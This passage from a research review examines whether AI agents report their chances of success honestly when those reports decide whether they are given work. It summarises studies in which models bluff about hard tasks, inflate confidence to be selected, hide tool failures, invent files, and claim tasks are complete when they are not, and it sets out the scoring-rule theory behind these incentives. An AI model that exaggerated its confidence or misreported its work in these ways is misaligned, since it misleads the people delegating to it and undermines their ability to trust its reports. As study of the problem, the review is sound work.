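When a model is this overconfident, lowering its estimates is bound to improve their calibration, so Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the estimates had fallen more for bad patches than for good ones. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that didn't, so the search for bugs only made it more pessimistic in general. Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. The search may have helped those two models tell good patches from bad ones, but with 100 tasks neither difference is statistically significant.

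Statistics can correct general overconfidence more cheaply. A common method, Platt scaling, uses past results to fit an S-shaped curve that converts each stated probability s into a corrected one:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βs)).

The constants α and β come from the past results. This method cut the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, far lower than the search for bugs achieved.

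As long as β is positive, the corrected probabilities rank tasks in the same order as the stated ones, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. But the corrected probabilities cluster around the true average of 35%. At this AUROC, if the model's scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, only about one task in 20 gets a corrected probability above 46%.

An engineer with a break-even chance of 0.7 would therefore delegate nothing, just as she would if she knew only the average. If she could catch failures and redo the work herself, her break-even chance might be 0.25, and she would delegate about 95% of the tasks, compared with all of them if she had no report. Under the same assumption, the AUROC would have to reach about 0.79 for one task in ten to get a corrected probability above 0.7.

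Recalibration still protects her from acting on a false 73%. But she needs results from similar tasks to fit the curve, and has to refit it when the operator changes the model or she starts assigning a different kind of work.

### Do models hand over the questions they would miss?

A model might know more about its abilities than its stated percentages suggest. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this without asking for percentages. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a series of difficult questions and can either answer each one or pass it to a teammate. It tries to maximize the team's number of correct answers. Before the game, the model sees how the teammate did on similar questions, so it can judge how good the teammate is. Ackerman had already tested each model on the game's questions and could check whether it passed the teammate the ones it tended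 to miss.

Most models tended to keep questions they had earlier answered correctly, but the effect was weak. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation between a model's earlier result on a question and its decision to keep that question never exceeded 0.3 (1 would be perfect) after Ackerman controlled for visible features such as topic and question length. Newer models generally did better.

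A team with perfect self-knowledge would beat its stronger member. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 managed this, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some models were also reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record. OpenAI's models showed this reluctance almost everywhere, which suggests that training had made them prone to answer questions themselves.

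The models relied heavily on how hard a question looked, and they often misjudged the difficulty. Several were more likely to delegate questions that called for a number, although they did better than average on those. In an earlier interim report on the game, *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, Sonnet 3.5 kept delegating questions that called for a person's name, although its accuracy on them was about average.

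Showing the models their own past results helped them delegate. In the interim report, several models delegated well on multiple-choice science questions but gained little or nothing from delegating short factual ones. When the record of their past results also showed which factual questions they had got right, they delegated those well too, and they repeatedly cited the record in the explanations they volunteered. The improvement therefore seems to come at least partly from the record. An engineer who has such a record could draw the same conclusions without asking the agent.

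*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) raises a similar doubt about whether models have knowledge specific to themselves. It compared models' predictions of their own behavior with their actual behavior on several tests, including one of capability. Frontier models predicted their own behavior no better than small models predicted theirs, and the frontier models' predictions fit the small models' behavior about as well as their own. The predictions seem to reflect how AI assistants behave in general. A principal with one agent can still use such general knowledge to judge which tasks are hard for AI. It is much less useful for choosing between two agents, because both would give roughly the same assessment of a task regardless of which was better at it.

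### Training models to predict their own success

The standard way to train a reasoning model rewards it for correct answers and nothing else, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that confidence counts too. The model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right, and receives

1 − (q − 1)² if the answer is correct, and −q² if it is wrong.

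If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Some rewards for honest probabilities lack this second property. If the penalty were the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would earn more, 0, by deliberately answering wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed rewards reduced accuracy in practice, mostly on harder questions, where a deliberately wrong answer is most likely to earn more than an honest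 attempt.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In July 2025 they reported these results, where "other subjects" is an average over question sets that played no part in the training:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
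| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Unlike statistical recalibration, this training improved the ranking as well as the average, with almost no loss of accuracy. The model's confidence was still far off on unfamiliar subjects, with an error of 0.21. The model also gave its confidence after working out an answer, which is easier than predicting success on a task it hasn't started.

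Later attempts had mixed results. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes trying a similar reward on a 14-billion-parameter model. The model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 during the longest run, while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. These runs involved little tuning, so they show only that the method doesn't always work easily. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) points out that a model's stated confidence can be unstable even after such training. Its alternative measures confidence by how much a model's repeated answers agree in meaning. Training then rewards agreement among correct answers and disagreement among wrong ones. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps stated confidence but has the model rate its reasoning as well as its answer.

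*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied the idea to agents that take many steps. At each step, the agent stated its chance of completing the task, and training rewarded it more the closer that number was to the final outcome. In a simulated household, this cut calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the agent's success rate. Its AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the exact reward, compared with a rise of 0.02 for an agent that had learned only to state its confidence in the right format.

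High scores can be misleading here because an agent that has already taken many steps is often stuck. In related tests on recorded runs, a formula that used only the number of steps and the length of the output reached an AUROC of about 0.8. Hathidara therefore distinguished between recognizing which tasks are hard and recognizing which attempts at the same task are bad. The trained agent could recognize from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell which attempts at the same task would fail. The engineer needs the agent to recognize hard tasks when she is deciding whether to delegate.

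This ability may not extend to new kinds of task. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) trained vision-language models on their own success rates, then tested them on new kinds of task. Before training, the models overestimated their accuracy by 13 to 16 points on average. Afterwards, their estimates were within 2 points. But when given pairs of tasks, the trained models picked the one they were better at only 39% to 63% of the time, which is around chance, so they had learned their overall accuracy without learning which tasks they were better at. Hathidara's agent was given new examples of a familiar kind of task, where it is easier to apply what it has learned about its failures.

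All these rewards depend only on accuracy. If reporting high confidence also got the model more work, it would have an incentive to overstate its confidence.

### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity offers another way to estimate its chance of success. The probes described earlier could predict success on mathematics and coding problems before the model began its answer. A simpler signal is the probability the model assigns to each possible next word as it writes. When the probability is spread over many words, the model is in some sense uncertain.

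In the Delegate Game, a model's decision to hand over a question correlated more strongly with this kind of indecision about the answer than with whether its earlier answer had been correct. The correlation with indecision reached almost 0.5 for the best model. Models therefore seem to have some access to an internal sign of uncertainty. That sign is imperfect, since the probabilities that models gave to their answers separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of only 0.5 to 0.75.

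Damani and colleagues compared several such signals on the model they had trained only to answer correctly. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50. The average probability of the words in its answer had a much higher AUROC, 0.72, but an ECE of 0.36, and its AUROC fell to 0.60 on the other subjects. A linear probe on the model's final layer did worse, with an AUROC of 0.55, and 0.53 on the other subjects. How well a probe works evidently depends a good deal on the model, the task and where it reads the activations.

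Training can also make an internal signal worse at predicting success. Before Hathidara trained the household agent and two others, the spread of their word probabilities predicted success better than their stated confidence did. After training, the probabilities were far more concentrated for every word, including on steps that led to failure. In a text adventure game, the spread's AUROC after training was 0.40, which is worse than chance, while the AUROC of stated confidence had risen to 0.72.

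The two approaches can work together. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* used a model's internal activity to teach it what confidence to state, and reached a calibration error of 0.031 on questions like those in training. After this training, a user can read the confidence in the model's answer. Customers of a hosted model usually see only its text, and for a reading of its internal activity they have to rely on the operator, which earns a fee when they delegate.

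## How language models report when the report decides whether they are used

A principal usually asks an agent about its chances of success to decide who should do the work. Arghal and colleagues put a language model in this situation by giving it the agent's role in the Confidence Game. They used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download and run.

The prompt stated the model's true chance of success, 85% on an easy task or 15% on a hard one, and the model had to report one of those two figures. The game lasted two rounds, and the user's break-even chance of success was 60%. The researchers varied how honest and able the user believed the agent to be, and how much the current fee mattered relative to the next one. They ran each kind of task 20 times in each of the 100 resulting combinations.

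The model overstated its chances on 56% of the hard tasks, claiming an 85% chance of success. It almost never understated its chances on the easy tasks, reporting 85% on 98% of them.

The model still bluffed less than the theory predicts. In 16 of the combinations, the only equilibrium is to bluff on every hard task, and the model bluffed on 72% of them. The prompt also made the model state the payoff it expected from each report, and these estimates help explain why it didn't bluff more. When the user was certain to accept a "high" report, the estimates implied only a 68% chance that she would. When the model's next fee was guaranteed, they included less than half of it. The model nearly always chose the report that was more profitable by its own estimates. A model that predicted the user's behavior more accurately would probably have bluffed more.

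The bluffing rate also depended on what the prompt made the model think about:

| What the prompt asked for | Hard tasks reported as "high" |
|---|---|
| The report alone | 86% |
| The report alone, after a statement that the user is rational | 83% |
| The report and a forecast of the user's decision | 71% |
| The report, after thinking through both rounds | 62% |
| Expected payoffs in both rounds, then the report | 56% |

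The 56% therefore comes from the prompt that produced the least bluffing, and it shouldn't be read as a fixed property even of this one model.

Every version gave the model a reason to bluff and permission to do so. The prompts behind these figures described it as a strategic agent whose report need not match the truth, and instructed it to maximize its fees. The experiment measures how a model follows those instructions, and provides little evidence about how often an ordinary coding assistant would exaggerate unprompted. It is still relevant to delegation because an operator can put a similar instruction in a system prompt that customers never see.

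### What the bluffing costs the principal

Arghal and colleagues put the measured rates into their two-round model to estimate the user's loss. The gains from delegation are what she would earn if every agent were honest, minus what she would earn with no agent. If she takes every report at face value, she loses 68% of those gains and keeps 32%. If she knew exactly how often agents bluff and how many are honest, she could treat reports sceptically and keep about 52%, but 71% of the original loss would remain.

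The engineer's example shows why scepticism recovers so little. Suppose again that half of her tasks are easy and half hard, and that every agent says "high" on all the easy ones and 56% of the hard ones. Out of 100 tasks, 50 easy ones and 28 hard ones are labelled "high", and the agents would succeed on about 68% of these 78. If she believes the label, she averages 5.88 per task. If she knows the bluffing rate, she sees that 68% is below her break-even chance, does everything herself and earns 6 per task, a gain of 0.12. With honest reports she would have earned 7, but she can't recover the remaining 1 because she doesn't know which 28 of the 78 tasks are hard.

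The unrecoverable share of the loss rises from 59% when 10% of agents are honest to 95% when 90% are. When most agents are honest, a "high" report is usually worth acting on, so the sceptic and the believer make nearly the same decisions.

If no agents are honest, a user who believes their reports does worse than she would with no agent unless at least 64% of them are able. A user who knows how often agents bluff can still earn less on average than one who believes them, if she is wrong about how many are able. This happens when more than 73% of these dishonest agents are able, because she turns away agents that would have succeeded.

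These percentages depend on assumptions more than they appear to. They average over an evenly spaced grid of assumed beliefs rather than beliefs observed in a real market. The researchers measured only first-round reports and assumed that strategic agents bluff on every hard task in the second round, where about two thirds of the believer's loss occurs.

### Questions the model has to judge for itself

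In a second experiment, Arghal and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice mathematics questions both plainly and as a round of the game. Each time, the model gave an answer and estimated its own chance of being right as a number between 0 and 1. They collected 1,088 pairs of plain and game responses, covering 478 different questions.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
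| Share of answers that were right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share right among reports of 0.9 or above | 0.868 | 0.740 |

Overconfidence doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from worse answers and the rest from higher confidence. The researchers couldn't find out why accuracy fell. It fell by about as much when they shortened the prompt, lifted the limit on output length, or removed the instruction to reason about the game.

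It matters more to a principal that the model's confidence became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The averages in the table imply that mean confidence in right answers stayed at about 0.90, while mean confidence in wrong answers rose from about 0.62 to 0.77. Part of that rise may come from questions that the model answered correctly when asked plainly but got wrong in the game. A principal who needs a 0.8 chance of a right answer to break even would have been right to act on reports of 0.9 or above when the model had nothing to gain, but wrong to do so in the game.

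The model also stopped using most of the scale. In the game, 56% of its reports were exactly 1. On questions where its plain confidence had been below 0.6, it reported 0.6 or more 65% of the time. Some of those reports would have risen anyway, since an unusually low first answer tends to be followed by a higher one. The experiment did not measure plain confidence a second time, so the number is unknown.

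### When the highest reports win

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included that control and tested three other models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with two agents running on each. For each of 200 web queries, all six agents first retrieved material and stated how confident they were that it was relevant. The researchers held the material and the first confidence fixed, then asked each model for a final confidence figure. The models had no tool for calculating payoffs.

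In one condition, the final figure had no consequences. In another, the system would use the two agents that reported the highest figures, and each of them would get 1 point. A third condition added an accuracy score of 1 minus the squared difference between the report and the outcome.

| What the final report affected | Mean confidence compared with the first condition | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
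|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0% |
| Selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Selection and an accuracy score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The last column shows what share of the agents whose first confidence was too low for selection gave a final report that was high enough. Merely asking again changed reports by an average of 0.185, up or down, but moved no agent over the cutoff. The crossings therefore look like a response to the reward for being selected.

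The accuracy score cut the average exaggeration by two thirds, although its penalty was small compared with the reward for being selected. Overstating by 0.3 loses an agent 0.09 points on average, while being selected adds 1, so an agent that cared only about points would have crossed almost whenever it could. Some of the restraint may have come from failing to do the arithmetic. In a separate test with the same kind of score, Zhou and colleagues gave the models a table of the expected payoff from each possible report, and 75.3% crossed. Those prompts also listed the rival agents' reports, which may explain part of the difference.

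The result extends the finding about gpt-oss-120b to other models and to a setting with direct competition. It doesn't cover forecasts, because these agents rated material they had already found. Two of the three models are small, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the shift came from each model.

### Models that add their bias to the truth

A benchmark built on Crawford and Sobel's model gave a very different result. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) told a language model a number between 0 and 1 and had it send one short message to a receiver, who would then choose a number. The receiver's goal was to match the true number, while the language model's goal was to get a choice higher than the truth by a stated amount b, as with the engineer and the agent's scope of autonomy.

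They tested eight models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and collected 39,569 messages. They scored how much the messages revealed from 0 (unrelated to the truth) to 1 (identifying which of 20 equal ranges contained the truth). The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which too often failed to follow the required format.

| b | Grades in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
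|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models mostly reported the true number plus b. If the true number was 0.40 and b was 0.12, the typical message was "0.52". At b = 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Like the models, people in laboratory versions of the game tend to reveal more than the theory predicts, though the models' exaggeration was unusually regular.

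A principal can subtract an exaggeration like this once she has seen enough results to learn its size. An agent that adds 0.1 to every estimate rates the engineer's easy tasks at 1.0 and her hard ones at 0.4, so she can still see which to delegate. If it rates both kinds "high", any correction she makes applies equally to both, and she can't use the ratings to choose between them.

Subtracting an agent's exaggeration works only as long as the agent doesn't respond by exaggerating more, as the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model would. In the benchmark, each message was a separate exchange and the models never saw how the receiver reacted, so they had no chance to respond this way.

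### What could account for the difference

The experiments differ in several ways that might explain why models pool at the top in some and preserve the truth in another:

| Experiment | Possible reports | What a higher report could win |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence Game, chance given | 15% or 85% | The same fee on every task |
| Confidence Game, mathematics | Any number from 0 to 1 | The same fee on every question |
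| Selection among web agents | Any number from 0 to 1 | The same point for every selected agent |
| Crawford–Sobel benchmark | Any short message | A choice at most 0.12 above the truth |

The first experiment allowed only two possible reports, so a model couldn't exaggerate a little, which may have raised the bluffing rate. That limit can't explain the results of the other experiments. On the mathematics questions, the model could have reported 0.7 instead of 0.6, but it usually reported 1.

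Exaggeration also makes reports harder to tell apart because they can't exceed 1. If an agent adds 0.3 to every report, true chances of 0.7 and 0.9 both become 1. Mean confidence in right answers to the mathematics questions was already 0.90, so this limit probably accounts for some of the lost discrimination. But on the questions that the model doubted, its plain confidence averaged only 0.30, and most of its reports still rose to 0.6 or more, even though there was plenty of room for a smaller exaggeration.

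The evidence on framing is mixed. In the benchmark, telling the models to maximize their own payoff instead of stressing honesty made almost no difference, so an instruction to pursue self-interest is not enough to produce pooling. Arghal and colleagues went further and told the model that its report need not be true. They also tried leaving that statement out, but the results were unusable because the model often assumed that a dishonest agent must report the opposite of the truth.

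The difference in payoffs is the most convincing explanation. In the benchmark, a greatly exaggerated report would have lowered the model's payoff if the receiver had believed it. With a true value of 0.2 and b = 0.12, the model's payoff was highest if the receiver chose 0.32, and far lower if the receiver chose 1 than if it chose 0.2. An agent that collects a flat fee has no such reason to limit its exaggeration. Reporting whatever number would bring the highest payoff if the receiver believed it would produce both patterns. In the benchmark that number is the truth plus b, and in the delegation experiments it is always high.

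Two comparisons within the experiments support this. In the benchmark, the exaggeration grew as b increased. In the web agent experiment, the average exaggeration fell by two thirds when the researchers added a score for accuracy.

The benchmark is also weak evidence that models would stay informative when vagueness benefits them. Hasani Balyani and colleagues worked out the receiver's choices afterwards from the whole set of messages, which removed any constant offset. The models therefore gained nothing by exaggerating, and the vaguer equilibrium strategy would have raised their average loss from 0.014 to 0.050 at b = 0.12. Some of the models could have used that strategy. When told how many grades the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did.

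No model appears in both the benchmark and the delegation experiments, so differences in training could also contribute. A cleaner test would give one model the same prompt and scale twice and change only whether its payoff depends on the truth.

### Reports of finished work

A principal can correct inflated forecasts only if she finds out which tasks succeeded, and she often learns that from the agent. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents admit failure when something prevents them from doing a task as instructed. They gave 11 models 200 such tasks, 40 of each of five types. The instructions offered no reward for success and put no explicit pressure on the agent. They counted an agent as honest if it mentioned the problem or said where its answer really came from.

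| Problem | What the agent did | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken file-reading tool | Answered without mentioning the problem | 63% | 28–98% |
| File lacks the information | Answered without mentioning the problem | 76% | 55–90% |
| File unreadable, similar file nearby | Silently used the other file | 54% | 3–90% |
| No download tool | Did not report the failed download | 72% | 30–98% |
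| | Made up the file | 22% | 5–43% |
| File does not exist online | Did not report the failure | 61% | 0–83% |
| | Made up the file | 45% | 0–70% |

GPT-5 always reported the problem when the file did not exist, but when it had no download tool, it failed to report the problem 73% of the time. Honesty in one situation is evidently weak evidence of honesty in a closely related one.

Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When Guo and colleagues dropped that requirement for three of the models, concealment on the file-reading tasks fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but 25–50% of the answers still hid the problem. A principal who accepts only a number or a tick may make it harder for the agent to report that something went wrong.

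These agents had no stated reason to deceive, and some of the concealment may be closer to carelessness than strategy. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response clearly signaled the failure, and one extra sentence in the prompt reduced it about tenfold. But unclear signals can't explain the cases in Guo and colleagues' study, where the broken tools returned error messages and some of the agents' logs recorded that they had found nothing just before they gave a confident answer.

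Newer models conceal less when nothing is at stake. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,532 pairs of tasks, each with a routine version and one that added pressure, a reward, weak oversight or a conflict between goals. On tasks that involved reporting what a tool had done, the models deceived in 2% to 24% of the routine versions and 27% to 81% of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 2% to 37%. Every model became more deceptive on every kind of task, so a low rate on routine tasks is a poor guide to what an agent will report when it has something to gain. The figures combine all four kinds of inducement, so they don't isolate the effect of a reward.

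Rankings of models also depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 36% of Xu and colleagues' tool tasks with an inducement, and in 58% of their long tasks even without one. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) checked agents' reports against records of their actions in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, also under pressure. It found no deception by Claude Opus 5 in any run its automated judge could classify, and few cases by GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest deception rate of the nine models tested. In one run, it used up its quota of email queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

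Agents that fail a task often report success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that explicitly announce when they are done, working in a similar set of simulated apps. In 75.8% of their failures, the agent said it had completed the task when the state of the apps showed that it had not. A second model can't reliably check the record, because such judges tend to take a long, complicated series of actions as evidence of success.

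Even a score computed from the finished work can favor the agent that lies. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the label was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion, so an operator who trained or chose agents by that score would have rewarded the false report.

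## Why paying for accuracy fails when the report also wins the task

The accuracy score that Zhou and colleagues added to their selection game made models exaggerate much less, but about half of the agents below the cutoff still claimed enough to cross it. The payoffs explain much of this, because a score can make honesty the best policy for an agent that cares only about the score, but not for one whose report also decides whether it gets the task.

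### Why truth is the best report when only the score counts

Suppose the engineer charges the agent the Brier score of its report once she has seen how the task turned out. An agent that reported a chance of success x loses (1 − x)² if the task succeeds and x² if it fails. If the true chance is p, the expected loss is

L(x) = p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x².

Its derivative with respect to x is

−2p(1 − x) + 2(1 − p)x = 2(x − p),

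which is negative when x is below p and positive when x is above it. The loss is therefore lowest at x = p. The same expression can be rearranged as

L(x) = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

The agent can't avoid the first term, because the outcome is uncertain even when the agent knows p. The second term is the expected loss from a false report.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Many sensible-looking penalties are not proper. If the engineer penalized the absolute difference between report and outcome instead of its square, an agent with probability p of success that reported x would have an expected loss of p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x. For any p above 0.5, this loss falls as x rises, so an agent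 with a 60% chance of success would do best to claim 100%.

Once the engineer scores reports this way, they are no longer cheap talk. An agent that claims 90% on one of her hard tasks, where its true chance of success is 30%, adds 0.6² = 0.36 to its expected loss. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) places scored reports between cheap talk and claims that the listener can verify, because the agent is free to lie but is penalized for it. The penalty for a small lie is very small, though, at only 0.0025 for claiming 5 percentage points too much.

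### What happens when approval has a value

Now let the report also decide whether the agent gets the task. Let v be the approval value, meaning what the agent gains from being given the task, and let w be the accuracy weight, meaning what it pays per unit of Brier loss. Leaving out the part of the loss it can't avoid, the agent chooses x to maximize

v × (chance of approval after reporting x) − w(x − p)².

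Only the ratio v/w affects the agent's choice, so we can set w = 1 and measure the approval value in units of Brier loss. An approval value of 0.04 then means that the penalty for inaccuracy is large relative to the value of approval. If the agent's fee is 1, the engineer must charge it 25 for claiming 100% on a task that fails. Even an honest report of 90% would cost the agent 2.25 on average, more than its fee, so she would probably have to add a flat payment to make the arrangement acceptable.

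The approval rule, which turns the report into permission to do the task, determines the form of the exaggeration. Suppose the engineer approves in proportion to the report, so that a report of 60% wins the task 60% of the time. The agent maximizes vx − w(x − p)², and setting the derivative to zero gives

x = p + v/(2w).

With an approval value of 0.04, every report is 2 percentage points too high, capped at 100%. The engineer's easy tasks are reported at 92% and her hard ones at 32%. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that anyone who knows the size of this shift can subtract it to recover the true figure.

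The engineer still can't make good use of the corrected figure. Under a proportional rule, she delegates 32% of the hard tasks and withholds 8% of the easy ones, so she averages 6.28 per task instead of the 7 she would earn by delegating only the easy ones. If she instead delegated only when the corrected figure was above 0.7, she would be using a cutoff, which would change the agent's incentive.

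Under a cutoff t, an agent with p below t gets nothing by telling the truth. The cheapest report that wins the task is exactly t, and making it pays whenever

v > w(t − p)².

With a cutoff of 0.7 and an approval value of 0.04, an agent benefits from exaggerating by up to 0.2 to reach the cutoff. Agents whose true chance of success is between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore all claim exactly 0.7, so correcting the reports can't distinguish them. Agents above 0.7 report truthfully.

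Zhou and colleagues derive the same condition for agents competing for a limited number of places. However heavily the platform weights accuracy, some agents will be close enough to the cutoff to gain by exaggerating. Crossing the cutoff brings the full benefit of a place, while the penalty for a small exaggeration is close to zero.

The table shows what this costs the engineer if every value of p is equally likely and she takes reports at face value:

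| Approval value, in units of Brier loss | Lowest true chance at which the agent claims 70% | Success rate of reports raised to 70% | Engineer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | – | 6.45 |
| 0.0025 | 0.65 | 67.5% | 6.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 65% | 6.40 |
| 0.04 | 0.50 | 60% | 6.25 |
| 0.16 | 0.30 | 50% | 5.65 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 35% | 4.00 |

Her loss is five times the approval value in every row. Up to an approval value of 0.09, she still does better by believing the reports than by doing everything herself, which earns her 6.

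The damage also depends on how many tasks lie just below the cutoff. The engineer's original example has none, because her hard tasks have a 30% chance of success. An agent would have to exaggerate by 0.4 to win one, and would lose 0.16 by doing so. If the approval value is below 0.16, the agent reports truthfully on every task and she earns the full 7.

### When the decision gives the forecaster a motive

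Economists and computer scientists knew of this conflict well before anyone applied it to language models. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm studied a principal who asks an expert to forecast the results of several options and then chooses one. In their model, the expert doesn't care which option the principal chooses, but the principal sees only the chosen option's result, so she can score only that forecast.

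Suppose the engineer has to pick one of two ways to build a feature and asks the agent how likely each is to work. The true chances are 60% and 10%. If the agent reports these honestly, she picks the first, and the agent's expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it reports 5% and 10% instead, she picks the second, and its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The agent can therefore lower its loss by steering her toward the method that will probably fail, because that method's outcome is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm showed that a scoring rule can stop being strictly proper in this way when decisions depend on the forecasts.

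*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers an expert with a direct stake in the decision. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the town park, or rent a banquet hall if the chance of rain is above some threshold. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback. The mayor can score the forecast wherever she holds the ceremony, because everyone will see whether it rains. But if the true chance is just below her threshold, the forecaster gains more from the booking than it costs to overstate the chance of rain.

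Boutilier proved that a score that ignores the expert's stake can't prevent misreporting in general, then designed payments that cancel the stake. Hiding the threshold reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. In the engineer's case, an agent that thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 faces the same choice as under the proportional rule, so it still adds v/(2w) to its report.

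Delegation has both problems. The agent gains from getting the task, like the forecaster who wants the hall booked, and the engineer sees how it performs only if she delegates. Suppose she penalizes the agent by its Brier loss, but only on delegated tasks. If approval is worth 0.04, an honest agent with a 90% chance of success expects to lose 0.09 and gain 0.04, so it does better if she refuses. It would seek only tasks on which its chance was above about 96%. If she instead rewards it with 1 minus the Brier loss on delegated tasks, approval itself brings a reward, so the agent claims at least 70% on every task. To keep the score separate from the decision, she would have to test the agent on refused tasks too, which would use some of the effort or money she was trying to save.

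### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

In May 2026, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, extended the argument to agents that also choose what to attempt. They consider three goals:

- Helpfulness: the agent always chooses the most valuable action.
- Calibration: each report equals the agent's true chance of success with that action.
- Autonomy: the principal approves every action.

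The paper proves that no agent can fully achieve all three if its most valuable action sometimes has a chance of success below the approval threshold.

Suppose the engineer asks for a feature that the agent has a 50% chance of building, and her cutoff for approval is 70%. The agent has three choices, each of which sacrifices one of the goals. It can propose the whole feature and report the 50% chance, and she refuses. It can propose the whole feature and claim 70%, which wins approval with a false report. Or it can propose a reduced version that it has a 90% chance of completing and say so truthfully, which wins approval for less useful work.

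An agent rewarded for both accuracy and approval will often give up accuracy. This is more worrying than the impossibility result, which takes only a few lines to prove. Helpfulness determines the action, calibration determines the report, and on some tasks that report is too low for approval. That is hardly alarming, since a cutoff exists to stop some actions, and an engineer who wants to keep the riskiest tasks doesn't want full autonomy in the first place.

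This definition of calibration is stricter than the usual one, and the impossibility can disappear under the usual one. If 80% of the engineer's tasks were easy, an agent could report its average chance of success, 78%, for every task. It would be calibrated in the usual sense and would always clear her cutoff, but a constant report would be of no use to her.

The model behind the theorem assumes that the agent knows its true chance of success exactly and the principal doesn't. The principal announces her approval rule before the agent reports, and the agent can't opt out. A score applies to every report, whether or not she approves, and each task is independent of the others, so the agent has no reputation to protect. Real agents violate several of these assumptions. For example, an agent that misjudges its own chance can report below the cutoff by accident or above it without meaning to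 exaggerate.

Lovén and colleagues also prove that a proportional approval rule can't sort tasks perfectly, while a cutoff set above the break-even chance can if the approval value is small enough. The engineer can then make the right decisions despite the false reports, but she has to allow for the exaggeration when she sets the cutoff.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out only meeting all three goals perfectly at once. An agent may still come very close. No approval rule can add more than the approval value, v, to the agent's payoff, so the agent never gains from an exaggeration that reduces its accuracy payment by more than v. With w = 1, the largest exaggeration is therefore √v, which is 0.2 when v = 0.04 and 0.05 when v = 0.0025.

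Under a smoothly rising approval rule, small stakes do even less harm. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the accuracy the agent gives up shrinks with the square of the approval value. Under the proportional rule, an approval value of 0.04 raises the agent's Brier loss by only 0.0004. Halving the approval value cuts the increase to 0.0001.

Scoring is also better than the usual alternative, standard training on human preferences. Lovén and colleagues note that such training contains no strictly proper score. If raters like confident answers, nothing in the training objective penalizes the gap between a report and the truth. Adding a score limits that gap, even though the agent still has an incentive to win approval.

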